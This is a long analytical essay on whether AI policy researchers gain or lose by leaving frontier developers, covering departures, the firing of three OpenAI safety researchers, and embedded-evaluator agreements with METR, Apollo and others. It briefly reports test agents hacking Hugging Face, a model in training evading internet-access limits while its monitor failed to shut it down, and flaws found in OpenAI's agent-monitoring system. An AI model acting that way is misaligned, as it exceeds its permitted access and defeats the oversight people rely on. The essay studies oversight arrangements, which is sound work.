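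Outsiders therefore waited only weeks for a newer Astra, but they did not get the test results. Anyone writing about whether developers can control their models would want to know which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and how badly, and some OpenAI employees knew this before the press reported any problem. OpenAI publishes accounts of its models' misbehaviour, but it chooses when to do so and how much to include.

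OpenAI has also disclosed information that narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders. In November 2026, it showed how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same measure and proposed using it to help pace AI development. If they all did, an outsider could follow one kind of progress without working at any of them, though she would still depend on each company to keep publishing.

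### Colleagues and plans

Researchers also lose access to usage data when they leave. OpenAI now releases some of its own, so a departing economist mainly loses the ability to use the company's internal data to study new questions.

Access to colleagues is harder to replace. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until autumn 2026, is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as linking informed outside readers with the teams that built the models. He had to work closely enough with those teams to understand their work, and no published document could have answered all his questions.

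The job also changed Robinson's mind. When he joined in 2023, he was sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people who predicted catastrophe, but three years later he could no longer rule catastrophe out. He may have seen evidence that outsiders lack. But Talking Points Memo also raised the possibility that anyone absorbs many of a workplace's assumptions after three years there, in which case outsiders would be missing less than his change of mind suggests.

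Early knowledge of a company's plans matters most when a decision will be hard to reverse. Since late 2024, OpenAI has sold reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps in a "chain of thought" before answering. People can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In summer 2026, some AI company workers discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. A rule against such designs would be much easier to agree on before companies depended on them.

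Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the change. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Most people first heard about the issue on 1 September, when the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".

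Greenblatt foresaw the problem without working at OpenAI, but he was unusually well connected. A policy researcher at an ordinary university might have read about it only in September, when everyone else did. A former employee starts with good connections, but they last only as long as the people she knows stay at the company and feel free to talk to her.

### Influence on launches and safety rules

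Brundage had already given OpenAI's executives and board much of the advice he had to offer, so he may have lost less influence than his title suggested. Some of his influence also outlasted his job. His teams had started external red teaming and produced the first system cards, and OpenAI continued to publish system cards after he left. But a researcher who has left can no longer object if the company weakens a procedure she set up.

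Robinson had a good deal of this kind of influence. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, as the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. The framework sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages the risks of its advanced models. Robinson could shape these rules directly as he drafted them, while an outsider who wants to change them has to persuade the company or a legislature.

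Robinson resigned anyway, and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had come to think the trouble was OpenAI's culture. The company releases systems, finds problems as people use them, and then improves the safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees some failures, which become more dangerous as the models improve.

One of his examples shows how little a written procedure can achieve by itself. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its security, but later reported that a model in training had got around limits on its internet access. It said the monitoring system had alerted staff but failed to carry out the planned automatic shutdown.

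According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but judged it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. In his essay, he asked AI companies to use the safety expertise of fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and called for new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. Robinson, who had helped write OpenAI's own rules, told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that government regulation was required, having concluded that stronger incentives would have to come from outside the company.

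After spending three and a half years on the work, he had little reason to belittle it, so his opinion of its limits deserves weight. It is still one person's opinion, and OpenAI disagreed. The company told reporters that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching problematic behaviour earlier in training. Mint also quoted the company as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as it had just done by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

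That decision is the best evidence that people inside can still stop a launch. Employees ran tests, the results were bad, and OpenAI withheld a product it had planned to sell. But the decision came after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under heavy pressure from politicians and the press. Executives might have given the same results less weight a year earlier. The case also involved safety testing, and a policy researcher who writes a memo on licensing may never have a similar chance to make executives listen.

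### Rosie Campbell's farewell

Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI suggests that some researchers lose their influence before they decide to leave. She joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers using OpenAI's models, then moved to Brundage's policy research team. In her farewell message, she told colleagues she was glad that OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research". Her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and whether digital systems could be sentient.

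After Brundage left and OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, she could not see a place for herself "to continue doing this kind of work internally". She expected to pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She later testified that managers had offered the team's members other jobs. That is consistent with her account, since a job on another team would have kept her access to colleagues and models without letting her continue the research.

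In her message, she urged her colleagues to "try to say true things even if they are inconvenient" and wrote that some changes over the previous year had unsettled her, but she did not complain about publication review or describe a paper that anyone had stopped. Someone in her position would sensibly compare leaving with the best job still available inside the company, because her old job is no longer an option, however much influence came with it.

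### Dean Ball's case for going inside

Dean Ball made the opposite move to Brundage's, announcing in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. According to Ball's *Biography*, he had been the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. After leaving the White House, he worked at think tanks and advised several groups, including the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the nonprofit that Brundage founded.

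Ball gave his reasons in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He believed that frontier developers would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI. An outsider can describe this in general terms but cannot see how a developer makes such decisions or what its staff have already tried. Ball found that his ideas remained "hopelessly abstract" from outside, and decided that he could not advance them without joining a developer. He added that this resulted from his own career path, and that other people could do good AI policy work elsewhere.

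Ball's new team, Strategic Futures, reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. It covers catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, the labour market, and relations between developers, governments and society. It works on proposals for legislation and internal company rules. Ball particularly wanted to work with technical staff to understand emerging risks and how AI was developing more broadly.

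Ball and Brundage disagree less than their opposite career moves suggest. Brundage also thought that much depended on the companies, because regulation left so many decisions to them. But he had spent six years learning how OpenAI worked and wanted to publish more of what he thought, while Ball had been publishing freely and lacked first-hand knowledge of a developer. Each moved to get what he lacked. Alternating between working at a company and publishing independently might be better than doing only one, although readers will still discount some of what a former employee writes.

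Ball could also publish his newsletter, posts on X and a book due in 2027 without approval or edits from OpenAI, and he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. Brundage had not described having this freedom. Ball called it the key factor in taking the job and said he could not have accepted without it.

Ball named some exceptions. He might be legally barred from discussing a lawsuit involving OpenAI, particularly if his job had given him private information about it, and he would not reveal future products or other confidential plans. These are mostly ordinary reasons for keeping quiet, and they apply whether or not the information makes the company look good. But OpenAI is sued often, so the exception for lawsuits could cover many topics. Ball also expected to adjust his tone to his new role, as he had at the White House, and stressed that he would make those decisions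 himself. Authors also decide for themselves when to self-censor, so readers cannot tell whether he has only changed his tone or has dropped a point.

Ball's exemption covers his personal writing. He did not say his team's papers would escape review, and those papers are the in-house research Brundage was complaining about. Ball was also in a strong position to bargain, because he had a readership, a publisher and a recent job in the White House, and could have turned OpenAI down. A newly qualified economist would probably not get the same terms.

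### Whether the exemption has held

By late November 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had broken its promise. Ball had expected to publish two or three newsletter posts a month. After his first six weeks at the company, he returned with *These Parchment Barriers* and apologised for a long hiatus. He called those weeks eventful, and they included the attack on Hugging Face, so he may just have been too busy to write. The post launched a blog for his team on OpenAI's website, and he wrote that the views were his alone. He cited the Hugging Face incident as proof that agents can act in ways their operators did not authorise, and warned against letting any company or small group of companies control the economy.

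In September, OpenAI executive Dean Ball called for an end to the "race" to develop AI. He argued that human experts could no longer, or soon could not, give strong guarantees that the most advanced systems would not do dangerous things, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). In October, he told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people in the industry shared this "silent consensus" because they thought that future was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November, OpenAI published an adapted version of the talk on its website, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026),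 with a note that the views were not necessarily the company's.

None of these opinions put Ball in direct conflict with OpenAI, though they are strong for an executive at a frontier developer and some communications departments would have tried to tone them down. In the week Ball called for an end to the race, Altman told employees that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with its rivals, as Exame also reported. The Harvard lecture criticised the whole industry, and OpenAI was comfortable enough with the argument to publish it.

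A post that supported a bill OpenAI was lobbying against, or that blamed OpenAI's executives by name for a safety failure, would be a harder test of the exemption. When he joined, Ball predicted that he would not disagree sharply with the company, because he shared many of its aims. If he is right, he may never write such a post.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Balesni. Security staff had asked them the previous month to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside researcher, whom Balesni says investigators identified as Greenblatt. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

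OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company generally keeps employment matters private and did not publish its evidence. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

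The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was on the team OpenAI assigned to work with the nonprofit METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the investigation, so Korbak had a reason to talk to him. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He says he had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters.

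Wang says OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts without seeing its evidence. The company may have found messages that the researchers have not mentioned. The researchers may equally have done what their managers had encouraged until a leak embarrassed the company. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported the view of Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist that summer, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical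 secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

The case is limited evidence about freedom to publish, because none of the three says that OpenAI fired them over a paper, and they worked on safety, not policy. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their letter, in which they wrote that they had previously been able to raise concerns and "disagree openly". That supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated internal debate. They complain that the rules for dealing with outsiders were unclear and that the company punished them under those rules without warning.

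Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, its silence about the offence leaves other employees unsure what to avoid. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who knows that three people lost their jobs after an investigation into contacts with an outsider, but not exactly what they did wrong, will probably talk to fewer outsiders. Outside researchers would then lose some of the informal conversations they depend on.

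Wang also claimed that OpenAI had pushed out others in suspicious circumstances before these three. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders cannot resolve this dispute either, so it adds little to the case for retaliation. But for a researcher deciding whether to stay, both episodes show that the company can suddenly end her access and influence.

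As an insider, Balesni was also able to put his case to a board member and a senior executive, which few outsiders could have done. After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders agreed publicly that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Agreeing that a commitment is necessary is much easier than making one, though, and they may have held this view before he raised it.

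### Who takes over

A researcher's departure from OpenAI has almost no effect on the company's decision-making if it replaces her with someone just as good, but everything she would have contributed is lost if it closes her post.

Brundage's responsibilities went to several people. Achiam's Mission Alignment team took over some of the projects. Platformer reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and that Achiam became chief futurist. He too had left by August. Ball's team, which started in July 2026, has a remit much like Brundage's, covering both public policy and OpenAI's own preparations. In that sense, Brundage has a successor, but OpenAI took about 20 months to appoint one, and several people had moved or left in the meantime.

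Ball, the successor, had drafted policy for the administration then in power, whereas Brundage had been at OpenAI since its early years and had spent his career studying AI policy. OpenAI may have wanted someone who could work with that administration, and Ball's knowledge of government could make his advice more useful than Brundage's would have been. That background could also make him slower to criticise decisions he had helped shape. His public writing so far gives no sign of undue caution about risk.

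Other senior people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal, a co-author of the 2023 paper on AI agents, had left in July. Axios reported who would replace the chief revenue officer but named no successors for the safety and ethics posts. The article was mainly about OpenAI's business leadership before its planned IPO, so the omission is weak evidence that the company left the posts empty.

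The people most likely to resign over a company's conduct tend to object to it more strongly than those who apply to replace them. OpenAI could therefore fill every vacancy with a capable researcher and still end up with fewer people who would argue against a launch. A researcher who leaves cannot prevent this, but she can count it among the disadvantages of leaving.

### A break-even comparison

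Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher has time for ten papers. If she stays, the company lets her publish six, and readers give each one 70% of the credit they would give an independent paper, so her published work is worth 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 fully trusted papers. If she leaves, she publishes all ten, but without inside information each is worth only 80% as much, for a total of 10 × 0.8 = 8. With these numbers, staying is better only if her internal advice is worth more than the difference of 3.8 papers.

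The 70% is roughly in line with the survey evidence on distrust of conflicted research, but the other figures could easily be different. Changing them one at a time moves the threshold:

| Assumption | Value of papers if she stays | Value of papers if she leaves | Advice must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| She can publish all ten papers from inside | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
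| Outside papers are worth only 50% because she knows less | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Readers give a former employee 85% credit | 4.2 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Advising takes half her time if she stays | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 |

An exemption like Ball's, if it covered her research, would make staying much easier to justify, because her advice would have to be worth only one paper. A wider information gap would also make staying easier to justify. The gap matters most for research on unreleased models, where outside work might lose half its value, and least for work such as a paper on how Congress should fund a regulator. But advice takes time, and an adviser who spends half her week in meetings has to achieve a great deal in them to justify staying.

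The thresholds in the table range from 0.8 to 5.9 papers, but her advice could be worth anywhere from nothing to far more than ten papers. If it changes nothing, she should leave under every assumption in the table. If she persuades executives to delay one dangerous model, she may do more good than she would in a career of publishing. Staying could even do harm, for example if her presence reassures legislators that the company is more careful than it is.

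The value of her staying also depends on what she adds beyond her replacement. Suppose her advice is worth five papers, which on the original figures is enough to justify staying. If her successor's advice would be worth four, she adds only one by staying and should leave. If the company would close the post, she adds all five. She may not know which will happen when she decides. Brundage could not have known in October 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team that took over some of his projects, or that it would later hire Ball.

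Even a researcher who knows her company well will struggle to estimate this term. Suppose that changing one major decision is worth 100 papers, and that nobody would replace her if she left. On the original figures, she should stay if she has more than a 3.8% chance of changing such a decision in the time it would take to write the ten papers. Even after six years of meetings with executives, she could not tell whether her chance was 5%, in which case she should stay, or 2%, in which case she should leave.

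## Outside research with inside access

A researcher who wants inside information without an employer's publication review can try to get access by contract. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with some of its staff's access and under agreed disclosure terms. Most study model safety, so they do not write the kind of paper Brundage wanted to publish. But much more is public about their terms than about the rules for a company's own staff, and comparing the terms helps show which limits come with the information and which come with the job.

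### Testing models before release

METR, the nonprofit where Tom Cunningham now works, was testing developers' models long before any company invited it to work inside. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other backers in six months.

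In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR (2026) published the same notice about approval with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and read the model's raw chain of thought. A right of approval would let the communications team block a finding because it is embarrassing.

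There is no sign that OpenAI used the right in this way on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. He said none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions.

Readers have to take his word for that, but such a statement is still very useful. Suppose that a quarter of all evaluation reports lose an important finding to redaction. If evaluators may not mention the cuts, a reader has to assume a 25% chance that any given report is missing something important. Honest evaluators who are allowed to mention them can tell the reader which reports to doubt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's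 conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

A company can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But Anthropic had relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that it did not publish, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave them out. The right to comment on redactions is therefore of limited use if the company decides what goes into the first draft.

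### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's agents for misbehaviour. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

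The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although evaluators could in some earlier projects. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

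On paper, these terms were worse than METR's for GPT-5, even though the access was deeper. Some of the secrecy was justified, since a full account of how to escape monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do it. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators had not meant the pilot to give the public a complete view of the system. But OpenAI said it had already fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The security argument for hiding a flaw weakens once the flaw is fixed, and a delay with an end date would protect the company about as well as permanent silence. Security also does not explain why the researchers could not say that something was missing.

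### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced much better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

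Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had a strong bargaining position because Dario Amodei had publicly promised embedded evaluators in September and few organisations had METR's experience. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

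Reports differ on whether METR can see the architecture, or internal design, of Anthropic's models. NDTV's version says that model architecture is off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter Reuters report, instead lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. METR can warn readers that a relevant detail is missing if it can see the architecture but not publish it, but if it cannot see the architecture, it may not know there is anything to warn them about. The dispute at OpenAI over models that reason with fewer written steps shows why this could matter, since changes in design can make a model harder to monitor.

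UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, and compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the agreement is voluntary and can end. Evaluators may not, however, own shares in Anthropic or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

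Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's.

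At Anthropic, the evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to publish. Secrecy alone doesn't explain this, because people who see less have fewer secrets to give away. Anthropic may want to know an organisation before it gives up control, and it has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Still, at the lowest tier the company can refuse a report for any reason, and that same power makes in-house publication review so hard to trust.

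### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, after Amodei's promise, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements differ in subject, length and publication rights.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but Zvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring, though the scope of that second assessment was still under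 discussion.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. It cannot share results about models that only OpenAI uses. Outsiders know least about those models, so a policy researcher would learn little from Transluce's published work about the gap between private and public systems. A second assessment planned for early 2027 is more relevant to policy because it would cover how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

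Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's. It will use its own tools to study what happens inside a model during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings as the work goes on. OpenAI had earlier discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought it would be worth more as an independent firm selling to several developers. That plan gives Goodfire a commercial reason not to embarrass its customers, and Anthropic's investment means it would presumably fail Anthropic's own test of independence.

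### Apollo's disclosure terms

Apollo's announcement, which Zvi quotes at length, gives the clearest account of how an outside finding reaches the public. The account begins with limits on what Apollo can investigate. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Its access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because the data are unfavourable.

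Apollo then writes two reports, which must include its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The word "simply" leaves room for dispute, because most of what Apollo learns about an unreleased model will be confidential, and OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to remove an embarrassing passage. Apollo would need to check whether OpenAI lets it publish the same kind of detail when the result is good.

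If material is redacted, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It keeps its right to publish an independent conclusion, but readers may not see the evidence behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot a first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

Under the strictest term, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo has access to the system's logs for that weekend, it can check them and report the gap. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and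 how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

This rule helps keep employees' mistakes and office gossip out of the report, but checking a story with the company may also reveal who told it. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If only three of them worked on monitoring, managers could easily guess the source. An engineer who remembers the dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni may decide not to mention the weekend at all, and that omission would not appear in any redaction notice.

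The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Who pays | Company control of the text | What the company may remove | Can the authors say so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on GPT-5 (2025) | The model and some of its reasoning | METR, with access from OpenAI | OpenAI's approval required | Sensitive information | Yes; METR listed the cuts |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August 2026) | Internal code, documents and some staff | METR takes no payment | Broad public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Sensitive information | Not independently |
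| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies offices and laptops | No veto | Customer data, privileged information, some architecture details | Yes, and METR can dispute the cuts |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November 2026) | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Redactions, but Apollo keeps its conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, with the effect on its conclusions |

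Payment is the least documented of these terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach to payment. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, a weak source for contract terms, OpenAI pays assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to results. Even so, an evaluator may hope for another contract. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* also commits it to preventing a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. That risk exists when developers choose their evaluators, because an evaluator that insists on strong publication rights can lose the work to one that does not.

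### The objections, and OpenAI's reasons

Critics mostly accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees matter because they "tell you what you're missing", according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee without approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance.

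Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise. He said nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had fired both men and they dispute its reasons, so they are not neutral, but the published terms support their main point, since a colleague would not need permission to talk to an engineer.

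Zvi also objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This matters more to policy researchers than the missing Slack messages, because a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments needs to know whether companies keep them. Apollo could assess its four claims perfectly without finding out. Zvi nevertheless welcomed the evaluators as credible and the investigations as valuable. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who found METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

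OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about what they have learned informally. In its announcement, the company said the protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

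The worry about secrets is reasonable because evaluators work for competing developers. METR now has agreements to work within both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to small groups within the organisation. But even a careful evaluator is one more target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

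OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for controlling what employees say. ITPro reported that California sued the company the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Lawyers facing such a case would want to know what staff were telling outsiders who planned to publish. That explains the attestation rule, but it doesn't make the rule any better for readers, because the employees who know most about an incident may be the ones the lawyers most want to keep quiet.

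None of these reasons requires every developer to ban Slack or keep a list of approved employees. Anthropic also has secrets, yet it has encouraged its staff to share information with METR. OpenAI can fairly reply that Anthropic's arrangement is new and untested. The real test will be whether METR can publish a report that Anthropic wants to stop. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it was already doing this kind of work before the agreement.

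### Programmes for outside economists

Economists are closer to Brundage's field than the safety evaluators are, and the programmes for economists have less detailed public terms. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, in which selected outside researchers use its tools and data for projects on AI and the economy. The company promised "credible, independent evidence". It said that projects would have set milestones, rules for handling data and "review processes", but did not explain in the announcement who reviews a paper, on what grounds, or whether OpenAI can refuse permission to publish.

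Those details could determine how much people trust the results. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a company's right to review a paper based on its data reduced trust more than any other conflict of interest. An economist in the Exchange may have to accept such a right. A short public promise from OpenAI to check papers only for personal data and trade secrets, and to finish within 30 days, would help both her and the company.

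OpenAI can also influence the research before anyone writes a paper. It judges proposals partly by their "fit with Exchange priorities", along with rigour and feasibility. The first cohort has 14 projects, and its researchers include the economists Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of Berkeley. People with established university careers are secure enough to turn down a bad contract or complain about one in public. But they cannot study a question if OpenAI rejects the project or refuses the data.

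The Economists in Residence are more like employees. According to OpenAI's page on its research collaborators, they join its economics team part-time to lead their own work and contribute to the team's research. The three it lists hold posts at Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and Wharton. OpenAI also has doctoral students as visiting researchers. The page gives no publication terms for either group. If OpenAI blocked a paper, a professor would still have a salary and other projects, but a student might lose a year's work on a thesis chapter. The same review clause would therefore put much more pressure on the student to choose a safe topic.

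Anthropic supports outside economists through its Economic Futures Program, which offers research grants and Claude credits, and it publishes data from its Economic Index. Anyone can analyse this data without approval, as with the figures OpenAI released in October, but they cannot request additional variables that might change their findings.

### Limits that follow access and limits that follow employment

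Outside researchers who get inside access also face limits on publishing confidential details. METR signs non-disclosure agreements even though it takes no payment for its assessments, and even Anthropic's generous terms allow redactions. A researcher who left OpenAI to escape every restriction would face some of them again if she asked to see an unreleased model.

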